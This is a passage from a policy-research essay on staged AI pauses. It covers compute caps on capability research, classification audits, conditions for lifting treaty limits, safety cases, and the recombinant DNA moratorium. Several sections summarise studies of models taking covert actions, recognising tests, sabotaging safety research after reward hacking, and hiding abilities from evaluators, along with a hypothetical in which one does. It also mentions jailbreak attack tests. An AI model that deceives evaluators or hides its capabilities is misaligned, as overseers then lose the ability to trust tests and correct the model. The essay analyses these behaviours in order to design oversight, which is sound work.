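A cut from 64% to 15% leaves research with about a quarter of its previous share. In Larsen's relationship, a tenfold cut slows research sixfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. If that exponent holds for smaller cuts, k is (64/15)^0.78, or about 3.1, and a year's delay requires a T of a little under six months. Gan assumes a weaker relationship, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. In that case k is about 2.1, and the same delay requires a T of about eleven months.

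A gain of a year is therefore plausible if an intelligence explosion is six months to a year away when the cap begins. If it is further away, the same cap gains more time, provided it lasts. If it is only two months away, the cap gains two to four months.

A cap on capability research's share of compute also lets the amount it uses keep growing. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a 15% share will match the original 64% after about a year. Capability research would still be slower than without the cap. A longer stage would need a falling percentage or a limit on new data centres.

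elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps about as highly as rules that keep new models out of AI research, or slightly higher, and would ideally combine the two. The cap has its largest effect immediately, and the other rule matters more later in takeoff.

### Separating safety from capability research

A cap on capability research works only if auditors can distinguish it from safety research, but the same experiment can serve both purposes. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots much more useful. A project that teaches a model to follow long instructions reliably might belong to either a safety team or a product team.

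Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They want a definition that experts can apply without constant disagreement, and that still slows AI progress when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss useful capability work.

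The simplest rule that meets those requirements would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower rule so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and the public keeps access to models. Public access spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do.

However, strict definitions can make safety research harder. Improving the alignment of a new frontier model usually involves training it, which may also make it more capable. If this training counts as capability research, it has to compete for the same 15% as everything else. Work on old or small models would be easier to classify as safety research, but less relevant to the systems that worry people most.

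Companies would have strong reasons to relabel capability research as other work. To make this harder, Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, the sample would miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the share were a fiftieth, the sample would miss it 55% of the time. A reader would also have to recognise the relabelled project from the company's description, so auditors would still need to see the code and data.

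Some capability work uses too little compute to matter to the auditors. Westover and Sheffield consider this work negligible, which is reasonable as long as researchers need large experiments to make progress. But a researcher can have a valuable idea under any cap and test it properly when the cap ends. Moving the best capability researchers to safety teams would reduce this problem more than moving chips, though it is hard to see how a regulator could stop them thinking about their old work.

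Companies could also stockpile training data before a cap, as they could before an inference-only rule. Under the disclosure rules, generating or filtering it counts as capability research, but only once logging has begun. Logging should therefore start before anyone announces a date for the cap, and auditors should record what data each company already holds.

### Publication as a substitute for judgement

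The August proposal is meant to avoid the classification problem. Companies would, with limited exceptions, have to publish the code and results from their safety share of compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

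Publication reduces the incentive to cheat but does not stop safety research from raising capability. All competitors would receive the same advance, including those in countries outside the rules. The rule does least to discourage a company well behind the leaders, since such a company has fewer secrets to lose and may care more about speeding up the field than about staying ahead of rivals.

Requiring publication could also make the research worse. A company might keep its newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, leaving researchers to study less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Safety researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure that companies still published any progress in capability. These exceptions would bring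 back some of the judgement that publication was meant to replace.

The group considers another approach competitive with this one. Auditors would check that companies were using the compute for safety, estimate how much the results would help their frontier models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. The November proposal goes further and relies on audited classification of all of a company's compute. Publication seems better suited to tests, theory and work on older models, while private auditing seems better suited to experiments on unreleased models. Published and privately audited work could both count toward a single safety minimum.

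### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Both proposals would take compute from capability research and give customers more of it. Gan asks whether some of the compute for safety research should sometimes come from customers' share. In his scenario, a company running at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. He takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's example.

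Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. Using this compute for safety early reduces the risk to 51%, because knowledge gained early makes every later step safer. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

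Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In the model, though, some danger comes from each increase in capability and some from every month that people use a dangerous AI system. Slower progress does not change the first kind and prolongs exposure to the second. It also makes customers wait longer for the compute that capability research will free up when takeoff ends.

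Which source of compute causes less delay when cut depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is large, cutting some of it causes little delay. Gan favours cutting research when it uses more than 64% of compute. He reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those accounts, the proposals are right to take compute from research.

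The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the starting risk and the rate at which Gan assumes safety research reduces it, so it is not evidence that safety research works that well. His model can compare ways of funding safety research, but it cannot predict how much safety a given amount of compute will produce.

### How well alignment training carries over

Experimental results on that question are mixed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information from its user, 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

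That is a large improvement from a modest amount of training, and it carried over to new situations. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, which makes misbehaviour less likely, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. A few serious failures also remained.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training, which used chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both helped.

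Together, the two papers suggest that more compute for safety can produce real improvements, especially if researchers use it for varied training and for tests that resemble actual use. They provide much less evidence about whether the improvements will persist in a far more capable model, or in one that deliberately hides its aims.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause and believes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. If Lifland is right, the year gained by a compute cap is useful mainly for negotiating a longer slowdown.

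### Putting AI to work on alignment

AI could make safety research much faster, but it will probably speed up capability research first. A capability researcher can try a change and see whether a test score improves. A safety researcher may not know for years whether a method works, and safety research depends more on new ideas than on engineering. Giving both kinds of research the same AI models could therefore widen the gap between them.

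People can use the first pause to narrow the gap between safety and capability research. They can build tests that give quicker feedback on safety research, including deliberately misaligned models on which AI researchers can practise detecting and fixing misalignment. Governments could also let safety researchers use a new model before capability researchers do.

### Security and protection against misuse

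Progress on security is easier to measure. A company can hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights, fix the weaknesses they find, and then have them try again. The AI Futures Project thinks slower AI progress combined with urgent security work might even increase the American lead over China, since rivals could no longer steal a new model soon after a company trained it. Security work is also a good use of an early pause, when current models can teach researchers little about stronger ones.

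Protection against misuse needs compute for as long as people use the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute. This figure does not measure how much harm the monitoring prevents. Testers could estimate that by sending harmful requests through the monitored system and counting how many it stops, although a determined attacker may find methods the testers did not try.

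### Provably safe systems

Some researchers hope to replace tests with mathematical guarantees. A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, not just the cases somebody tried. AI can now help with difficult proofs, and a computer can check them, so researchers could advance this work quickly during a pause. Stating what to prove is harder. A theorem that an AI will never cause serious harm needs a precise definition of harm and an accurate description of the world in which the AI acts.

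In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) still treats it as an open question what guarantees, if any, people can have in controlling AI agents. He describes a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues showing that an agent must contain a model that predicts how its surroundings change if it can fully observe them and performs well enough on a rich set of multi-step tasks. This could help researchers know what to look for inside an AI, but it does not guarantee what the AI will do.

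Research on provable safety is therefore a long-term use of the time gained by a pause. It could produce results sooner for small components, such as the software that controls a data centre's outside connections, because engineers can state exactly what such components must never do.

### Specialised AI for science and medicine

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes redirecting development towards what he calls Tool AI. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system could be extremely capable in medicine or science without combining all three. To encourage companies to build such systems, he would make companies strictly liable for harm from systems that do combine all three, and protect them from that liability for more limited tools.

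Redirecting compute and research to specialised AI tools would give capability researchers useful work and let people continue to benefit from some AI progress. It would do less for alignment, since researchers learn little about controlling a general agent by building a system that predicts protein shapes. Some specialised tools would also be dangerous. A model that helps design medicines might also help design poisons, so governments would have to judge each field separately. A company that builds its medical system by training a general model and restricting how people use it would still be doing the capability research that the pause was supposed to stop.

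## Writing the conditions for moving to the next stage

The parties to a staged pause eventually have to decide whether each stage is over. Most proposals for limiting AI describe the limits in detail but leave this decision vague. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke notes that some people see the lack of consensus on an ending as a barrier to any agreement. A government has a reason not to join an agreement if it cannot tell how it would get out.

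Finke assumes a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute, and expects the parties to raise the cap gradually, with a relaxation condition for each increase. Meeting a termination condition ends the treaty for good. A high enough cap has the same effect as no treaty, so termination is the extreme case of relaxation.

Good conditions make a treaty more likely to end because it has achieved its purpose, rather than earlier because a party wants to leave. Drafters have little to copy, because none of the eight arms control and environmental agreements in Finke's survey includes criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit clauses deal with how one country may leave.

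### Four tests for a condition

Finke proposes four tests for a condition. It is accurate if it holds only when the parties have really dealt with the risks, even if companies work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. It is verifiable if everyone can tell that it holds and trusts the evidence. It preserves sovereignty to the extent that a country remains free to change its mind. It has precedent if a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

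It is hard to write a condition that is both easy to verify and relevant to the danger. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but its passing doesn't show that the danger has fallen. Rival governments could argue for years about whether a more relevant condition, such as "alignment is solved", had been met.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking is for governments that fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Sovereignty comes second because Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips. Without that power, compliance depends mostly on reputation, and a country that feels trapped may break the treaty.

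### Seven types of condition

The table gives Finke's ratings, with the most important test first.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
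| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A treaty with no exit condition is not necessarily permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A country can also sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. (The paper's text rates precedent for this option as low, although its table has medium.)

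If the treaty has a fixed time limit, developers who expect it to lapse can spend its last year preparing to restart. Opponents of renewal also know when to lobby. A withdrawal clause protects a country from being left behind, but it has low accuracy because it does not measure whether AI has become safer.

A single global project would replace competing companies, so its managers could slow down for safety without losing to a rival. But the project might become more powerful than any one member state, which few governments would want. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits could end, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

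Preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy. It covers safety research, defences against misuse, and society's ability to cope with shocks such as sudden job losses. One version would require each government to submit a plan for handling advanced AI at home and abroad. Finke says that measuring overall preparedness is an open problem.

That difficulty leads to the last option, in which the parties agree on the limits now and decide later on the conditions for lifting them. Members of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer similarly promised to do research before they promised to cut emissions. AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would impose the limits at the start and postpone only the conditions.

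The choice of condition depends heavily on how much governments care about accuracy. If each rating is scored from one to three and all four tests count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with nine points, and preparedness ties for second with eight. If the tests are instead weighted four, three, two and one in Finke's order, preparedness beats the time limit by 23 to 19. The weights are invented, but the results suggest that governments only mildly worried about AI will tend to choose a time limit.

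The weighted scores also put the absence of incidents second, at 21. This is surprising because Finke considers a lack of incidents only weak evidence of safety. The medium rating this criterion received for accuracy looks generous.

### Five years, with the conditions to follow

Finke recommends a mixture, in which the limits would last five years while the parties set up a new organisation to draft the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and the parties would need to agree to them. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

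The notice period is based on construction times. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to train at the cap and started building a data centre, a member could give notice when construction began and be free to train before the outsider was ready. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the fastest schedule for one of a gigawatt or more is twelve months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that other researchers analysed, so most are longer.

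The same clause would help a member that wanted to race. Finke assumes the United States leads China by about seven months, and four months is more than half of that lead. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI.

Writing the conditions later would let the drafters see how safety research had fared under the limits. But an unchanged compute cap would lose much of its effect in the meantime. After five years, it would permit models that today would need 243 times as much compute as the cap allows, at the rate of progress in MIRI's draft treaty, or 100,000 times as much at Epoch AI's best guess. Finke accepts that a compute cap alone would not pause AI progress. The new organisation would therefore need a rule for lowering the cap during the five years and another for raising it afterwards.

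Finke also mentions a way to avoid setting conditions for relaxing limits. Governments could ban specific dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and leave everything else unrestricted. A ban that matched the danger exactly would never need loosening, but enforcing it would require tests that companies cannot cheat, which do not exist yet.

### Limits that stay until the danger has passed

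MIRI's team would not set an end date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
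- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. The team says the details are open to debate.

These conditions track the danger more closely than a date would, and they are harder to meet by accident. But the limits may prevent people from meeting them. Researchers can build a long record of success with weak models below the cap, but that is poor evidence about superintelligence. Better evidence would require stronger models, which the treaty forbids. The monitored project could provide it if the parties let the project train slightly stronger models, one step at a time, while everyone else stayed under the old limits. The project would then have to start before the other three conditions were met.

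Leaving is also much harder under MIRI's draft than under Finke's plan, which is meant to let members leave in time to compete. MIRI's team wants to make sure that a country has no chance to compete after leaving, so its draft requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the country must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members may sabotage or attack its facilities.

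A government that wanted to leave would probably not cooperate with its own disarmament. The team acknowledges this and mentions switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chips, but its draft does not require them.

### What happens if the parties cannot agree

Under Finke's plan, the treaty ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. On the natural reading, the cap lapses if they don't agree. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay as they are unless the United States and China both approve a change. A single refusal would therefore end the cap under Finke's plan but keep the limits in place under MIRI's.

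The default matters even if it is never used, because each government bargains with it in mind. If the limits lapse by default, the government most eager to resume can wait, and the others have to offer it something to stay. If the limits remain by default, the most cautious government has that advantage.

Deadlock is likely when many countries must agree. Finke's treaty would have 33 parties, NATO's 32 members and China. If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all accepted would be only 51%. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement is enough.

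Both defaults are risky. If the limits lapse, every company restarts on the same day with the chips and untested ideas it has saved up. If they stay, the treaty may outlive its purpose, and governments that see no way to lift it will be more tempted to cheat. MIRI's team expects that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

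The danger can grow under a fixed compute cap, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. Under MIRI's draft, emergency reductions to the cap lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them, so either government can block a lasting reduction as easily as an increase. If research on better methods continues despite the draft's ban, this rule could keep the cap in place while the danger grows.

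Plan A defaults to caution at its largest step, since the second pause can continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved. It has no comparable rule for the many smaller decisions before that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because the new abilities a model gains in use could make its earlier safety tests worthless. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

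A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A argues that it lacks the main thing an agreement should supply, a way to settle disputes. Under the plan, the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres, so both would want to know what steps would come before an attack. In nuclear deterrence, radar can detect a launch, but the critic argues that the warning sign of dangerous AI would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. The critic also doubts that any voting rule could satisfy both governments.

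One of the plan's authors replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. That fairly answers someone who prefers a race, but it gives little help to officials drafting the treaty. Even without settling who outvotes whom, they could at least add a default, such as keeping a disputed training method off-limits until both governments approve it.

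People who disagree about pausing also disagree about what a single country should do by default. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, thinks developers can build AI safely and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that rule, development continues until someone finds convincing evidence of danger. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. His condition for resuming depends on a rival's behaviour, so it could be met while the AI was still unsafe.

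Keeping the limit seems the better default for a single small step, because a mistaken refusal delays progress by some months, whereas a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. This argument weakens with repeated refusals, as the delay grows and the agreement comes under more strain. A treaty could address this by requiring a new vote every year and a public statement of exactly what evidence was missing.

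### What a passed test proves

The obvious evidence for moving to the next stage is that models have passed tests for dangerous abilities, but many of these tests measure abilities far below the level of a catastrophe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's sample tests for biological and similar weapons, which could show only whether a model belonged in the lowest category of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends harder tests, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole process of designing and releasing a biological weapon, though these would be expensive to run. She would also require staff to report a worrying ability well before it reached the level that triggers a pause, to leave a margin for error.

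Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model recognises it and hides its abilities or aims. Training against deception may not solve this, because the OpenAI models that received it also became better at recognising tests. A high score can also mislead. If nobody had noticed the break-in at Hugging Face, the models' score would have measured their success at stealing.

A pass is almost no evidence of safety if dangerous models nearly always recognise the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of danger from 20% to 5%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always passes when it does, a pass reduces the chance only to 14%. If it recognises the test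 nine times in ten, a pass reduces the chance only to 19%.

Repeating the test helps little, because a model that recognises one version as a test will probably recognise the next. Testers can do better by making tests from records of real work, or by giving the model extra training that brings out hidden skills. A failed test is good reason for regulators to refuse a step, but a pass is only one of several things they need before they approve it.

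### Attacks, interpretability and incidents

In an attack test, people try to make a model produce harmful output despite its safeguards. Finke describes one in which testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent about 3,000 hours trying. They often got harmful output, but none of them got it on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

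The first result was weaker than it looked, because if nobody succeeds in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A popular model may face 1,000 hours of attack in a day. The calculation also assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers, but the public challenge showed that this is false. An attack test for a relaxation condition should therefore include a long public round and be repeated after every major change to the model.

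Attack tests measure protection against people who misuse a model, but they reveal much less about a model with harmful aims of its own. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might reveal such aims even if the model behaves perfectly. Much of this work looks for features, the separate concepts that together produce a model's output. Finke suggests a condition that would require developers to build a model above a stated capability and explain its outputs with a complete set of features that people can understand.

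Researchers have not agreed on how to turn this into a precise requirement. Completeness is the hard part, because the harmful aim might be in the few per cent that nobody can explain. A more practical condition would test whether one team of researchers can find a fault that another team has hidden in a model. If the team had to succeed in at least nine of ten trials, a method that finds half of all faults would pass only about 1% of the time. A method that finds 80% would pass 38% of the time, so ten trials could not reliably distinguish a fairly good method from an excellent one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

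Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but many developers regard provably safe AI as out of reach. Finke's version of this condition usefully adds that the provably safe systems would have to deliver a large share of the economic benefit that unrestricted AI would bring. Without that requirement, a proof about a tiny, useless system could be enough to lift the restrictions on all other AI.

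Incident records come from ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. These numbers are hard to use as a condition because they depend on how many people use AI and how many incidents companies disclose. It is also often unclear whether to blame the model, its maker or its user, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

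The larger problem is that while the limits are in force, incidents can involve only the models they allow, so a year without incidents is little evidence about the safety of stronger models. A serious incident is more informative, since a company that cannot control its present models has a weak case for being allowed to build the next generation.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together in an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how the work is usually divided. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers, such as a company's board or a regulator, receive it.

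The method puts the burden of proof on the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams present a safety case to a board before they resume training after a pause. They would present further cases before and after the main training run, before staff use the new model, and whenever it gains access to more data or systems. A team that could not make its case would have to stop, even if the only reason was that the science did not yet exist. She models this on the standard for nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

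Nobody can show anything similar for advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, but predicts a worse result. Reviewers would rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

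Westover also objects that reviewing each model's release would miss other dangers. Thieves could steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never used them to build a dangerous model. And if reviewers wait until a model is nearly dangerous, the company may not be able to stop in time.

Drafters can deal with part of this by requiring a safety case before training begins and making it cover security and the company's own use of its models, but they cannot remove the pressure by changing the wording. Safety cases therefore seem more suitable for ending a pause than for deciding when to begin one. During a pause, development stays stopped if the case is unclear, and reviewers have months to examine it. When companies are racing, reviewers with an unclear case must either halt a valuable project or let it through.

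### Who decides

Expert judgement is unavoidable, so the treaty must specify the question experts will answer. Finke considers asking a council for the probability that unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. The paper's example shows how easily a drafter can write the opposite of what they intend. It would end the agreement if this risk were substantially lower with the agreement than without it, but a large difference means that the agreement is working. A sensible condition would end the agreement once the difference had become small.

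Governments might not accept the council's answer. One may care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, or both may be willing to take more risk than the experts. Finke therefore also suggests giving the council the narrower task of judging whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to famous open questions. This would be easier to check, but the parties would have to choose the right problems in advance.

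Choosing the experts is difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to rate the risk higher. Who is chosen could therefore decide the result before anyone looks at the evidence. For an American project, she recommends appointing the board under the same rules as the one that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. That board has at most five members, with no more than three from one party, and the Senate must confirm them. An international panel could similarly limit how many members come from one country or have worked for the companies.

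She would also separate the people who estimate the risk from those who manage the project, because managers have a reason to want a low estimate. The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, and elected leaders would decide what to do about foreign rivals. A simple majority could make minor decisions that the board could reverse, but resuming training after a pause would need a larger majority.

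Finke and MIRI's team both let governments make the final decision. In Finke's plan, the new organisation drafts the conditions and the parties accept or reject them, which should keep the organisation from setting conditions that are much too loose or too strict. MIRI's draft gives the technical work to a body whose head can serve up to two four-year terms. That body can test permitted models and propose changes, but the United States and China can each veto the changes.

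### Pressure from both sides

Companies have the most obvious reason to push for early release. They can train their models on whatever the condition measures, pay for favourable research, or offer reviewers well-paid jobs. Finke would like companies to turn their own rules for releasing models into conditions that an international agreement could use. Commercial pressure can shape the wording of such rules. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, Anthropic's policy in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead.

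Pressure can also come from those who benefit when the limits last. A country that is behind may want more time to catch up, and so may a company with weak models and many customers. The organisation that writes the conditions could also want the limits to last, since its budget and influence may shrink once they end. Its staff could prolong the limits without being dishonest, because people who spend years looking for dangers will usually find another one to study.

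The parties can reduce both kinds of pressure by setting the test for each step before anyone knows which company will apply. To add a requirement later, the panel would have to publish the new evidence for it. The organisation could also have a permanent task, such as investigating incidents, so that its staff would not lose their jobs by approving a step. A determined government could still pressure its own experts, which is a good reason to publish how each member votes.

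### Reversing a step

A wrong decision matters less if the parties can undo it. They can lower a ceiling in a day, but companies may already have trained stronger models, sold access to them and published the methods. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them. The parties can therefore fully reverse a step only while the new models remain in data centres that inspectors monitor.

The treaty can use this by dividing each step in two. Companies would first train and study a stronger model without releasing it, and would need separate approval to release it. They would earn less in the meantime, and researchers would learn nothing about how the public uses the model. But if something went wrong in the first part, inspectors would know where every copy was supposed to be.

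Stopping should also be easier than continuing. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any worried member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but keeping it halted requires approval from increasingly senior people, and ultimately the board. This catches problems early and limits the damage from false alarms. The 30-day rule in MIRI's draft is similar, but between rival countries, the government that gains most from the higher ceiling can restore it by withholding consent to the cut. A safer rule would keep the cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it. To prevent abuse, the treaty could limit how many cuts the head of the technical body may order in a year.

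### One step, worked through

This example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. The United States and China have a ceiling on measured capability, backed by a compute cap. One step raises the ceiling by about as much as frontier models used to improve in three months.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A safety case that covers training, security and internal use; capability tests after extra training; 10,000 hours of attack tests and a 30-day public challenge; hidden faults found in nine trials out of ten; no unresolved serious incident |
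| Judge | A panel of nine experts, with seven votes needed, then both governments |
| Deadline | Six months after companies apply |
| Default | The ceiling stays; the panel publishes what was missing within 30 days, and companies may apply again |
| First six months after approval | New models stay in monitored data centres |
| Reversal | The head of the technical body restores the old ceiling at once if a model shows a listed dangerous ability, a serious incident occurs or inspectors lose access; both governments must agree to lift the order |

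Two companies apply in January. Their models do well on the capability tests, and the attack testers do not fully break the safeguards. On the twelfth day of the public challenge, an outsider does. Only four panel members vote for the step, so the ceiling stays where it is. The panel gives the attack test as its reason, and it cannot add new demands without new evidence.

The companies fix the weakness and apply again in August. This time eight members vote in favour, and both governments approve the step in January. In April, testers give one of the new models extra training and find that it had been hiding an ability to automate AI research. The head of the technical body restores the old ceiling that day. Inspectors lock the new models away, and the companies go back to their previous ones. If the companies had released the weights in January, the order would have come too late to keep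 other people from using the new models.

The deadline also limits the overall pace. If each application takes six months and companies can make only one at a time, they can advance at most two steps a year, half the old speed. One refusal a year would reduce that to one step, a quarter of the old speed. Governments that wanted faster progress could shorten the review, but they would have less time to discover that a model was hiding something. They could also allow larger steps, but each mistake would then be more serious.

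## How earlier research pauses and arms limits ended

Nobody has yet taken AI development through a sequence of stages, so the only record of how end conditions work comes from other fields. Biology has had several research pauses, and governments have limited warships, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into a bacterium that would copy them. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain would spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from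 animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading.

No law backed the request, but researchers universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume. They still did not know how dangerous the work was. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) say the hazards are "extremely difficult" to evaluate and rely on containment instead. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated risk, starting with strict rules and changing them as knowledge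 improved.

The best precaution was to substitute weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Researchers expected to breed such strains and make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they were still developing them when the pause ended. Three kinds of work stayed off limits: experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, experiments with toxin genes, and batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

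The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, issued detailed guidelines for it in June 1976. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how the agency then loosened them. A December 1978 revision required NIH to publish each proposed change 30 days before an open committee meeting and left the decision to the NIH director. Two revisions in 1980 reduced the required precautions. In July 1981, NIH exempted work with the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding.

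The agency could move this fast because it had avoided legislation. Congress considered at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, preferred guidelines to legislation partly because they were easier to revise. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace the 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and places lighter requirements on low-risk research.

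This case is the best precedent for starting strict and loosening with experience. But no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm, so the case cannot show whether the committee would have tightened the rules again in time. Researchers could also learn about the danger by doing the restricted work at small scale, behind barriers they trusted.

### Gain-of-function research since 2014

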